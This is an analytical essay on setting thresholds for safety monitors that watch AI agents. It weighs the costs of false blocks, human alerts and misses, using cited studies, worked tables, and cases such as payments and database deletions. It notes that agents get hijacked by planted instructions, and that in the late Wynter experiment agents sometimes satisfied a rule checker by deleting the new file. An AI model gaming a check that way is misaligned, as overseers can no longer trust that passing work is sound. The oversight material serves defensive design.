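| Strict | 0.5 | $2,500 | 7,999 | $3,300 | $402,460 |
| Middle | 1.7 | $8,500 | 400 | $8,540 | $28,500 |
| Lenient | 4.0 | $20,000 | 50 | $20,005 | $22,500 |

When retries are cheap, the strict setting is cheapest and the lenient one most expensive, the reverse of the order for human review. When each false block halts a job, the lenient setting is cheapest again. The middle setting is cheapest when a false block costs between about $0.79 and $33, so a developer who can't tell whether one costs $2 or $20 can still choose the right setting.

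### Measured break-even points

In the example, a false alarm does far less harm than a miss. That isn't always true, and a few researchers have measured the break-even point for cases where an alarm makes an AI model change what it is doing.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open models solve math problems in steps and state their confidence after each one. At chosen steps, Theron replaced the stated confidence with 10%, as an outside monitor might after spotting an error. When the figure was 10% rather than 95%, the models were more likely to recover from a wrong step, but also more likely to abandon sound reasoning after a correct step and get the wrong answer.

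The break-even precision is the loss on correct steps divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on wrong steps. This is OpenAI's formula with the cost of checking set to zero. The table gives results for models given an extra instruction to look for errors whenever confidence was below 50%, and the last column gives the break-even precision without that instruction.

| Model | Gain on wrong steps | Loss on correct steps | Break-even precision | Without the instruction |
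|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% | 67.3% |

A monitor with a precision of 50% would help Qwen and hurt Mistral. The figure for Phi-4 is the least certain, because it is based on only 25 wrong steps and 18 correct ones, and the model's loss on correct steps could be due to chance. The percentages are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in the earlier example because here a false alarm can ruin one answer and a correct alarm can rescue one. They are a poor guide for monitors that guard against rare disasters, but they show that one threshold won't suit every model.

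In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found similar differences among agents. They trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, they either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, yet using it on question-answering tasks cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, by about 26 percentage points. It hardly affected another agent, GLM-4.7.

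If interventions rescue a share *r* of the runs that would have failed and spoil a share *d* of those that would have succeeded, they help only when the failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). On a set of simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interventions could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the best of the tested methods produced a small gain. Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating *r* and *d* on about 50 tasks before deployment.

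The loss that an alarm avoids also depends on whether anyone can still prevent it. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs from the same point with different responses. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, the best response was to hand over to an expert in 46% of situations and to give up in another 48%, where even the expert could not finish the task. No threshold on the risk score can separate these two groups. When the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure, the loss from bad decisions fell from 0.51 to 0.09 on their scale. For a safety monitor, *S* should therefore include only the harm that a response can still prevent.

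### Review budgets and caps on false alarms

Many companies can't estimate what a miss costs, so they use simpler rules, such as flagging only as many actions as they have time to review. A company with eight hours of review a day can check 96 alerts at five minutes each, so it would choose the lenient setting in the example. This rule keeps the reviewers' workload steady even if the agents become busier.

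The company can't use a budget rule to judge whether its budget is right, because the rule gives the same threshold whether a miss costs $500 or $500,000. If the company hired enough reviewers to check all 408 alerts at the middle setting, and they still caught 90% of the real ones, its total daily cost would fall from $23,280 to $14,690.

Another rule is to cap the false-positive rate and choose the threshold with the highest recall under the cap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this rule to monitors that read a model's internal activity. The rule doesn't account for the cost of a false block or the number of dangerous actions. In the three-setting example, a cap of 1% would select the middle setting whether a false block cost ten cents or $50, and whether there were ten dangerous actions a day or none.

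A customary cap on false alarms can be far too loose. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. They counted each reset as a loss equal to ten times the duration of an ordinary successful attempt. Under that assumption, stopping a failing attempt early saves little, while a false alarm wastes a whole reset. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

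One real monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had stopped making progress. It was worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 1.0% with one robot model and 0.45% with another. The researchers had set it to cap the rate at 5%, and the rate reached about 7% in the test, so using the monitor cost more than never intervening. When they instead chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms at all. These results depend on the assumed cost of a reset, though the conclusion for the progress monitor held when the researchers varied the cost of time tenfold.

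Caps on false alarms are also hard to meet on new data. In one of Gao's tests, monitors predicted whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instructions. Three of them, set for a 10% cap, raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases.

Verifying a strict cap on the false-positive rate takes many harmless examples. A developer can set the threshold at the highest score among them. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is then below 5%, the developer needs 59 independent examples, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance that none of the 59 would exceed the threshold is only 0.95^59, or 4.8%. By the same calculation, a cap of 0.4% takes about 750 examples and a cap of 0.05% about 6,000. The examples have to come from separate tasks, since a thousand actions from one session may all resemble one another.

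### Why the area under the curve can mislead

Researchers often compare monitors by the area under the ROC curve, which covers every possible threshold, but a company runs its monitor at only one threshold. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two curves with the same area. If the false-positive rate must stay below 10%, one detector reaches a recall of 80% and the other only 50%.

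The curve's slope is more useful. It measures how many percentage points of recall a monitor gains for each additional point of false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold for a blocking monitor pays as long as the slope is greater than

(harmless actions / dangerous actions) × (cost of a false block / cost of a miss).

For the example company, the break-even slope is 9,999 × 0.10/5,000, or 0.2, when a false block costs $0.10, and 100 when it costs $50. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one adds 23 points of recall and 0.35 points of false positive rate, a slope of 66. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one adds 12 points of recall and 7.6 points of false positive rate, a slope of 1.6. Both moves save money if a false block causes only a $0.10 retry, and neither does if it halts a job at a cost of $50.

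*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues generally that the tangent to the curve matters, not the area under it. A classifier with a smaller area can be more useful, and one classifier is better than another whatever the costs only if its curve lies entirely above the other's. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further. Its author knows of no use of ROC curves that coherently informs a clinical decision. That seems too strong, because the slope rule uses the curve, though it also needs the costs and the base rate, which the curve doesn't contain.

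When the costs are uncertain, a cost curve shows how the best threshold depends on them. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, each threshold is a straight line showing its expected loss as the relative cost of the two errors changes. The best threshold for any relative cost is the one whose line is lowest at that point. In the example, the lines cross at the switching points of $0.79 and $33.

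Gao's results show that a monitor's area can be a poor guide to its usefulness. One monitor in the hijacking test had an area of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% cap, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. Part of this gap is probably because Gao calculated the area over single attempts but set the threshold for groups of up to ten attempts at the same task, which requires a higher threshold. In another test, on predicting a model's refusals, training a monitor for low false-positive rates reduced its area from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for a 10% cap, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell. A similar attempt for a 5% cap failed, so this kind of training isn't a reliable fix.

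A monitor can have a large area without detecting that anything is going wrong. Every failure in the robot study lasted until a time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps had a perfect area of 1.0. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a predictor for coding agents can similarly get a large area by identifying which programming tasks are hard, without using any information about a particular attempt. The paper recommends also calculating the area among attempts at the same task, and judging an alarm by whether the resulting action fixes the failure.

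### Imprecise scores from AI judges

To apply the break-even rule, a monitor has to estimate how likely each action is to be dangerous. Many monitors are AI judges, language models that evaluate another model's output, and the obvious method is to ask them for a probability. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticize researchers for often relying on such numbers without checking them. A well-calibrated judge's probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the actions it rates as 80% likely to be dangerous are dangerous.

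*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested judges' probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. When the stated chance that the first answer was better averaged 88%, that answer was better 76% of the time, and when the stated chance averaged 69%, it was better only 46% of the time. Probabilities taken from the model's internal word predictions were worse, with an average error of 27 percentage points against 12 for stated ones. The lowest group of stated probabilities averaged 17%, so these results give little evidence about whether a judge can tell 0.1% from 0.01%, as the example company would need it to.

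Choosing the most accurate model doesn't guarantee the best calibration, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) showed in a comparison of 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, though, and two models did better than a human tester.

Judges' scores are also coarse. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine models to answer yes-or-no questions and state their confidence. The models used between 1 and 13 distinct confidence levels, with a median of 6, and typically gave the same level to 58% of cases. This leaves few usable thresholds. If a monitor gave its highest suspicion score to 2% of harmless actions, no threshold could produce a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and the company could not use its middle or lenient setting.

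Recalibrating the scores doesn't create new levels, because cases with the same score still share one. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking of cases worse in all six tests. Combining the answers to ten separate questions about each case raised the median number of levels to 228, but it costs ten times as much and sometimes made strong models' rankings worse. About two-thirds of the cases in this study were positive, so the problem could be better or worse for rare dangers.

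A developer can have people label a sample of alerts in each range of scores and compare the share that are real dangers with the break-even point, rather than rely on the stated probabilities. This is expensive when dangers are rare. Between the company's lenient and middle settings, people would have to check about 1,500 alerts to find 10 real dangers, which would take 128 hours and cost about $7,700.

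### Guessed costs and changing base rates

The costs in the formula are usually guesses. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance of precision and recall "an opinionated guess" and let customers adjust it with instructions to the reviewer. But a wrong guess does harm only if it changes the decision. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with Mozilla's automated tests, which can fail because of a real bug or at random. The costs are two hours of developers' time for treating a real bug as random, one hour for withdrawing a good change, and 15 minutes for asking a person. Ignoring the failure takes the least time on average if the probability of a bug is below 12.5%, withdrawing the change does if it is above 75%, and asking a person does in between. The decision is therefore the same if the estimate is 30% when it should have been 50%.

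A company can use the same reasoning to decide which costs to investigate. If each false block costs $0.10, the strict setting is best as long as a miss costs more than about $630, so the company would choose it whether a miss costs $5,000 or $50,000. If each false block costs $50, the middle setting is better than the lenient one only when a miss costs more than about $7,600. An estimate of $5,000 is too close to that figure to decide between them.

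Base rates change too, for example when a company switches to a better-behaved agent. Suppose dangerous actions fall from ten a day to one. Only 0.23 of the 350 alerts that the middle setting adds to the lenient one, or 0.07%, would then be real. This is below the break-even point of 0.1%, so the lenient setting is cheaper even if reviewers never miss anything. A judge whose scores were accurate before the change would now overstate the danger about tenfold.

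In theory, a developer can correct for this by adjusting every score for the new base rate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tried such a correction when they moved eight small AI judges between different kinds of task. The correction made the scores less accurate in 49% of cases, because the tasks differed in more than their share of correct answers. A standard recalibration made the scores less accurate in 34% of cases when fitted on the old task, but in only 12% when fitted on 16 labeled examples from the new task.

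Recalibration can also make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. In another of their tests, it pushed many scores below a fixed threshold and raised the average cost of a decision from 0.51 to 0.73. A company that recalibrates its monitor should therefore choose the threshold again. It will also need more than 16 labeled examples. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, 16 random actions will almost certainly include none, so most of the examples would have to come from alerts and known incidents.

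## Whether human review and automatic blocking need different thresholds

In the cost example, the strict setting cost the least when the monitor blocked actions and let the agent retry, but the most when it sent alerts to people. Many engineers would expect the reverse, since a person can dismiss a false alert while a false block stops good work. Others would prefer a single monitor that responds more forcefully the more dangerous an action looks.

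### The case for more precise blocks

The argument has four steps:

1. A person who receives a false alert can dismiss it, and the work continues.
2. A false block stops good work before anyone has judged whether it should stop.
3. A false block therefore costs more than a false alert.
4. Catching a dangerous action is worth about the same either way, so a monitor should be surer before it blocks than before it alerts.

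Google holds static analysis checks that block work to a stricter standard than checks that only comment on code. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a check that stops a program from compiling must produce no effective false positives, while a check that comments during code review may produce up to 10%. Stopping compilation is a serious disruption, whereas programmers expect review comments to be imperfect and think about a suggested change before they apply it. Some teams also ask for checks that block new code from entering the codebase, and these are usually very specific and have no false positives.

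Google requires a check to be more than correct before it can break a build. For example, a detector of unreachable code may correctly report a block that a programmer has temporarily disabled while looking for a bug. The report would do no harm as a review comment, but a compiler error would stop the debugging.

Google's strict standard for build-breaking checks lowers their recall. Google acknowledges that many serious problems don't meet the standard, and it reports some of them in code review instead. It can block this selectively because less certain checks, human reviewers and tests come after the blocks. Google can also run a new check over its entire codebase and fix every existing violation before the check breaks anyone's build, whereas developers of an agent monitor can't test it in advance on all the actions the agent will take.

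Google's experience also casts doubt on the first step. The team that maintained its C++ compiler checks turned them into errors because programmers ignored warnings. If people dismiss correct alerts as readily as false ones, making alerts easy to dismiss is not an advantage.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, propose different thresholds for the two uses. Their monitor replays recorded runs of SWE-agent, which repairs reported bugs in software, and raises an alarm when the agent goes around in loops too much. They recommend the highest threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the lowest for alerting a person. The published percentages fit a test set of 400 runs, of which 337 failed:

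| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 (alerts) | 86.4% | 85.2% | 287 of 337 | 45 of 63 |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 220 of 337 | 23 of 63 |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 131 of 337 | 6 of 63 |
| 0.957 (automatic intervention) | 100% | 11.3% | 38 of 337 | 0 of 63 |

The alert setting flags 71% of successful runs, so it is much worse than its high precision implies. The precision is high only because 84% of all runs fail. Flagging every run would give 84.3% precision and 100% recall.

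The perfect precision at the other end is uncertain too. With only 63 successful runs, the test can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 5%, because a monitor with that rate would raise no false alarms in about one such test in twenty. If the agent failed in one run out of ten, a monitor with that rate and the same recall would have a precision of about 21%. The monitor also predicts task failure rather than dangerous behavior, and part of its success may come from recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this question about predictors of this kind. Cho and colleagues did not measure the burden of a reset or an alert, so their two thresholds illustrate the argument but don't test it.

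A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human review and automatic blocking more directly. An AI model judged 73 cases of attack on a computer network. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the system isolated a machine or user as soon as the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alerts that the model considered harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

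| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic response was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real ones. It took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless users or machines. Raising the required confidence to 95% cut this to 14 actions, 1.3 of them wrongful. The stricter threshold therefore prevented 0.7 wrongful actions a day, but also 1.3 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if wrongly isolating a user or machine does at least about twice as much harm as failing to isolate an attacker automatically.

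### The case for more precise alerts

The opposite view is that a monitor should be more precise when it alerts people than when it blocks actions automatically. People have little time to check alerts and pay less attention after many false ones, while an agent can try something else after a false block.

OpenAI designed its code reviewer along these lines. Automated checks grade the code a model writes during training, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for these checks to be oversensitive. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while the reviewer that OpenAI ships to developers has to infer what the programmer wanted, often from incomplete specifications. OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall" in the shipped reviewer in exchange for fewer false comments, because people stop using a tool that makes too many.

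Besides setting a higher threshold, OpenAI let the model search the whole project and run its code, whereas most earlier reviewers read only the proposed change and perhaps a few surrounding lines. With this access, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Developers can still instruct it to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between.

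By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. When it commented on a change within the company, the author altered the code 52.7% of the time. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led to an alteration, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people.

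If a comment counts as useful only when it leads to a code change, about 47% of the comments inside OpenAI were effective false positives, nearly five times Google's limit for code review. The comparison is rough because Google's percentage leaves out comments that people ignore, but it suggests that developers can value a reviewer that falls well short of Google's standard. OpenAI did not report how the same developers responded to a noisier version, so the figures show that the reviewer is useful but not that its emphasis on precision made it useful.

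The comparison with training also has a weakness, because a false alarm in training only lowers the grade of a practice answer, while a false block interrupts someone's work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that even in training, a model optimized too strongly to pass an oversensitive check may become too cautious. The case for sensitive blocking therefore depends on agents recovering easily when their actions are blocked in real use.

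Claude Code and Codex often recover after a blocked action, but smaller models have more trouble. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models with a guard that checks every tool call against formal rules. On customer-service tasks, the models succeeded 72.7% of the time without the guard, 68.9% with it, and 70.9% when the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint. These losses are small, and the hint helped every model except the largest, which did worse with hints than with a refusal alone.

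In a second test, the guard let agents read records but not change anything. This cut the success rate of direct hijacking attempts from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success did not fall on the harmless telecom tasks, which required no changes. Retrying can make up for a blocked action only if the rules permit another way to finish the task.

Blocked agents also waste retries. *MENTOR* (2026) describes "stalling", in which an agent repeats a blocked call, or tries other forbidden ones, until its budget runs out. This was the most common failure with guards that block without guidance. MENTOR's guard instead suggests an exact call that the rules allow.

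Some agents recover badly from any interruption. In experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, interruptions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. The researchers estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would raise success by only 4 to 8 percentage points. They were trying to prevent wrong answers. A company may accept a large drop in success to prevent a disaster, but it can't assume that a false block leads to only one retry.

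### The case for graded responses

Both arguments assume the monitor has a single response. A monitor could instead allow an action, warn the agent, refer the action to a person, block it or end the session, depending on how dangerous the action looks.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a system with four such responses: it allows an event, gives the agent feedback without stopping it, pauses for the user's approval, or blocks the event. If checks disagree, the system uses the most restrictive response. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard returns an invalid call with an explanation so that the agent can correct it. If the agent runs out of retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. Claude Code and Codex both allow most actions, refuse some with a reason, and stop or turn to the user after repeated refusals.

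Each response should have its own threshold because each has its own costs. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous action costs $5,000 and a person's check costs $5, and let *p* be the probability that the action is dangerous. Allowing it costs $5,000 × *p* on average. Asking costs $5 plus the losses from dangers that the person fails to recognize. Blocking costs whatever a false block costs, multiplied by 1 − *p*. The cheapest response then depends on *p* as follows:

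| Cost of a false block | Share of dangers the person recognizes | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 90% | below 0.11% | 0.11% to 8.2% | above 8.2% |
| $50 | 50% | below 0.20% | 0.20% to 1.8% | above 1.8% |
| $50 | 13.6%, as for Anthropic's testers | below 0.74% | 0.74% to 1.03% | above 1.03% |
| $0.10 | any | below 0.002% | never | above 0.002% |

Asking a person to review an action is the best response over a wide range of monitor scores when the reviewer is attentive and false blocks are expensive. That range almost disappears if the reviewer approves nearly everything. If a false block costs only a ten-cent retry, asking is never worthwhile, because the review costs more than the mistake it might prevent. A company that adds an "ask" setting without knowing how well its reviewers judge actions may therefore gain nothing from it.

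The example leaves out reviewer fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes it in a model of a guard that allows an action, blocks it or asks a reviewer. The model assumes that reviewers miss more dangers as their load grows. Under that assumption, each extra question makes the others less useful, so the best range for asking is narrower. The test used 125 hand-labeled actions and simulated reviewers, which is enough to try out the method but not to find the right thresholds for real people.

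Warning an agent can lower its success rate as much as undoing its action, even though a warning seems milder because the agent can ignore it. When Vasudev and colleagues added a warning instead of undoing an action, the most sensitive agent's success on question answering fell from 64% to 35%, slightly below the 38% with undoing. Warnings are also a poor defense against an agent that an attacker has hijacked, since it may ignore them.

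A more basic objection is that one suspicion score can't determine the right response. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, situations with the same high risk called for opposite responses. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its average error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions. A controller that learned from the results of different responses did better than a rule based on the risk of failure. On 300 new tasks, the controller handed over to a stronger model in 35% of runs, compared with 48% for the rule, and completed 45% of tasks successfully, compared with 37%.

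A monitor can avoid part of this problem if it grades actions by their possible consequences as well as by how suspicious they look. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that manage telecom networks. The system checks medium-risk decisions against fixed limits, sends high-risk ones to an independent AI model, and requires several models to agree on critical ones. Decisions that could do the most damage therefore get the most scrutiny, even if they don't look suspicious.

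### An unattended overnight job

Unless the company has someone on call at night, holding an action for human review blocks it until morning, and sending an alert doesn't prevent it, so the only real choices are to allow the action or block it.

Suppose that an agent takes 200 harmless actions that the monitor judges, and that the job fails if the agent can't recover from even one false block. If errors are independent, the chance of a failed job depends on both the false-positive rate and how often the agent recovers:

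| Share of false blocks the agent recovers from | Jobs that fail at a 0.4% false-positive rate | Jobs that fail at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 16% |

The two rates come from Anthropic's complete monitor and from its fast check alone. Blocking freely because agents can retry works for a long job only if the agent almost always recovers after a block. OpenAI reports that agents recover after more than half of refusals, but this figure includes correct refusals, so the recovery rate for false blocks alone could be higher or lower.

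Requiring near-perfect precision has a downside, because nobody is there to catch what the monitor misses. A graded monitor could allow lower precision for actions that can wait. If it blocks the agent from publishing a finished report, the agent can save the report and leave the decision for the morning, a delay of a few hours. But the whole night is lost if the monitor blocks the agent from installing a program that every later step needs.

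People leave agents running overnight, and too many approval prompts lead them to turn off the protection. Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex's ordinary approval prompts often make long background sessions impossible. So for many overnight jobs, the realistic alternative to an imperfect blocking monitor is no monitor.

### A payment

In one example from *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns agents that operate phone apps, a user tells an agent to look at some invoices but not to pay them. The agent may open an invoice, because that is part of looking, so *MobileGrail* marks pressing "Pay" as the first step that a guard should block. In another example, the user wants to share a report only with Alice, but the agent selects Mallory as the recipient two steps before it presses "Share". The guard may block the selection, since the mistake is already clear and easy to correct.

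Asking a person to confirm works better for payments than for most other actions, because a person can judge an amount and a recipient more easily than a shell command, and a short delay rarely matters. Sankar and colleagues built a guard for online retail that works this way. In their example, a hidden instruction leads the agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The guard blocks the charge because the customer has not confirmed it and the card doesn't belong to the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms a corrected version. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

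The refusal here only means asking one question of someone who is already in the conversation, so the guard can refuse every unconfirmed payment, however harmless it looks. Fewer than 1% of the refused payments might be fraudulent, but such low precision would hardly matter. This works only while payments are rare. An employee who had to approve a thousand payments a day would soon approve them by habit, so the company would do better to ask only about new recipients and unusual amounts.

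### A production deletion

The case against waiting for near certainty before blocking is clearest when an agent might delete live customer data. If the loss is $1 million, a false block costs $50 and a human reviewer recognizes half of the dangerous actions, asking becomes worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 0.001%, and blocking when it exceeds 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. The setting that Cho and colleagues recommend for automatic intervention has a recall of 11.3%. At that recall, almost nine in ten dangerous deletions would go through, and an alert that arrives after a deletion can only speed up the repair.

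*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that respond to cyberattacks, blocks every irreversible action until a person approves it, rather than relying on a suspicion score. The agent must also write a script that would reverse each action it proposes. Anthropic similarly advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

Human review is a weak protection if people approve database deletions by reflex, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The approval prompt should at least name the database and state how many records the agent would delete. A company could also require the person to type the database's name, which takes a few seconds for a deletion that may happen once a month.

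False blocks can also cause serious problems here. During an outage, an engineer may need to delete old logs immediately because a full disk has stopped the service. One of the wrongful actions in the network-security simulation isolated an engineer during an incident. A monitor that blocks deletions at a low threshold needs a quick way for an authorized person to override it.

### A robot that loses time whenever it stops

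In the RESCUE study of robot arms, an alarm resets the task, and one reset uses as many resources as ten ordinary successful attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 1,562 attempts in simulation, then restored the robot to saved points within them and simulated what would have happened under different responses, producing 128,340 alternative continuations.

With the robot models at full strength, no monitor was shown to be better than never intervening. None of the 15 combinations of monitor and robot setting showed a clear saving after accounting for similarities among the tasks. Yet when the same combinations were judged by five conventional measures of detection and timing, 61 of the 75 results were favorable.

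Stopping a failing attempt immediately saves at most the equivalent of 0.23 resets, while a false alarm wastes about 1.1 to 1.3 resets. Even an instant detector would therefore need a precision of about 83% to 85% to break even.

Real alarms come later, so they save less. On failing attempts, the stalled-progress monitor raised its alarms at step 133 of 220 on average, so it needed a precision of about 93%. Its actual precision was about 66%, and using it added 0.08 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

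A milder response, in which an alarm made the robot loosen its grip, back off and try again, added between a thirteenth and a third of the extra cost of resetting. This supports using graded responses, but with the robot models at full strength, the experiments did not establish that the milder response was better than ignoring the alarms. It also made recovery less likely under some other conditions. With deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often, one type of monitor did lower the cost in three of six evaluations, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed.

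All of this assumes that failures do little harm, as in the simulation, where the robot never broke anything. If a failing attempt could injure someone, a much less precise alarm would be worth acting on.

### How far the evidence from static analysis carries over

Google's two standards come from a setting that differs from agent monitoring in several ways, and some of these differences change the threshold.

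At Google, management typically doesn't require programmers to use static analyzers, so noise matters partly because it drives them away. An individual user of a coding agent has the same freedom and can often turn on a mode without checks. But a company can require its employees to keep a monitor on, even a noisy one. OpenAI's own settings require its employees to run Codex inside a sandbox, and the company's policy for Auto-review takes precedence over a user's. A noisy monitor still wastes time and attention, and employees may move to a tool that the company doesn't control. But when the monitor is required, the fear of losing users is a weaker reason for high precision than it was for analyzers.

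Real problems are also far more common in code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* observes that a large enough codebase contains almost any imaginable mistake. The team fixed 31 instances of one arithmetic mistake before enabling the check for it. A precision of 90% is realistic when real problems are this common.

For the hypothetical company with one dangerous action in 10,000, a monitor with a recall of 83% would reach a precision of 90% only if its false-positive rate were about 1 in 108,000. Anthropic's rate was more than 400 times higher. Google's 10% is therefore a poor target for an agent monitor. Meeting it would probably mean giving up most of the monitor's recall, even though reviewing alerts with a precision of 2% can easily save more money than it costs when a miss costs $5,000.

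A miss by an agent monitor can also be harder to correct than a miss by Google's analyzers. If a bug gets past the analyzers, tests or a reviewer may still find it, and a team can release a corrected version of an online service at fairly low cost. The Google paper notes that its reasoning may not apply to aerospace or medical devices. An agent's edit to a project file is like Google's bugs, because someone can review and reverse it later. Deleting a database or leaking a password can't be reversed that way, so these actions call for a lower threshold.

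The reader of an alert may also be an agent. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested three Claude models on 25 proposed changes with planted violations of a project's rules. Each model worked either alone or with reports from a commercial checker that gave each violation's location and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the program still compiled and kept its new feature.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker's reports |
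|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

At Google, programmers fixed only 16% of the FindBugs warnings they reviewed during a week set aside for fixes, and programmers at Facebook ignored nearly all of Infer's nightly reports. In the experiment, the agents acted on most of the reports they received from the checker, which Wynter's company sells. The planted violations were real, so the experiment shows only how agents respond to correct reports.

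False reports may do more harm to an agent's work than to a person's. When the models worked alone on changes that contained no violation, they usually edited the code anyway, apparently because they had been asked to fix problems. Agents also sometimes satisfied the checker by deleting the new file. Sonnet did this in 2 of 125 runs with a safeguard against it, and in 29 of 125 without the safeguard. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) gives an example of an analyzer mistakenly advising the removal of an "unused" part of a program, which would break the program.

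Google tolerates 10% effective false positives in code review because programmers think before they apply a suggestion. An agent that acts on every report turns a false alert into a wrong edit, so its alerts may need a precision closer to Google's standard for broken builds, unless it first checks whether the warning is correct, as CodeCureAgent does. But an agent doesn't get bored by repeated alerts, so the number of false alerts matters less than what the agent does with each one.

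Coverity's users dismissed correct reports that they could not understand, and agents do better when a refusal explains what is wrong. These findings are likely to carry over better than the percentages because they don't depend on how common real problems are.

### When blocks need more certainty than alerts

The arguments for precise blocks and for precise alerts assume different costs. Let *L* be the loss from a dangerous action, *F* the average cost of a false block after any retries, *V* the cost of a person's check, and *c* the share of dangers that the person recognizes in time. Compared with doing nothing, blocking pays when the probability of danger is above *F*/(*L* + *F*), which is close to *F*/*L* when the loss is large. Alerting pays when the probability is above *V*/(*cL*). Blocks therefore need more certainty than alerts when

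*F* > *V*/*c*.

The size of the loss drops out. A larger loss lowers both thresholds but hardly affects which of them is higher. With a check that costs $5, the switching point depends on the person:

| Share of dangers recognized in time | Blocks need more certainty if a false block costs more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | $5.56 |
| 50% | $10 |
| 13.6% | $37 |

A false alarm from Google's compiler checks breaks the build and stops a programmer who would have judged the same warning sensibly as a comment, whereas a false alarm in OpenAI's training checks does almost no harm. The two companies' practices are therefore compatible, and neither is evidence for a general rule about blocking and alerting. In the overnight job, *c* is close to zero, so an alert is not worth sending, however little time it takes to read.

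People who agree on this formula can still disagree, for example about how often agents recover from false blocks. If a retry costs $0.10 and a failed job costs $500, a false block costs about $5 on average when agents recover from 99% of them, and about $50 when they recover from 90%. That difference is enough to reverse the answer for a reviewer who recognizes half of the dangers. A company can measure the recovery rate by following up a sample of false blocks and recording how each job ended.

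The thresholds also depend on how quickly reviewers' attention declines. If false alerts make reviewers less likely to recognize real ones, *V* should include that loss, which favors fewer alerts and more blocks. The evidence for such a decline is strongest when real targets are very rare, and weaker when alerts are often correct.

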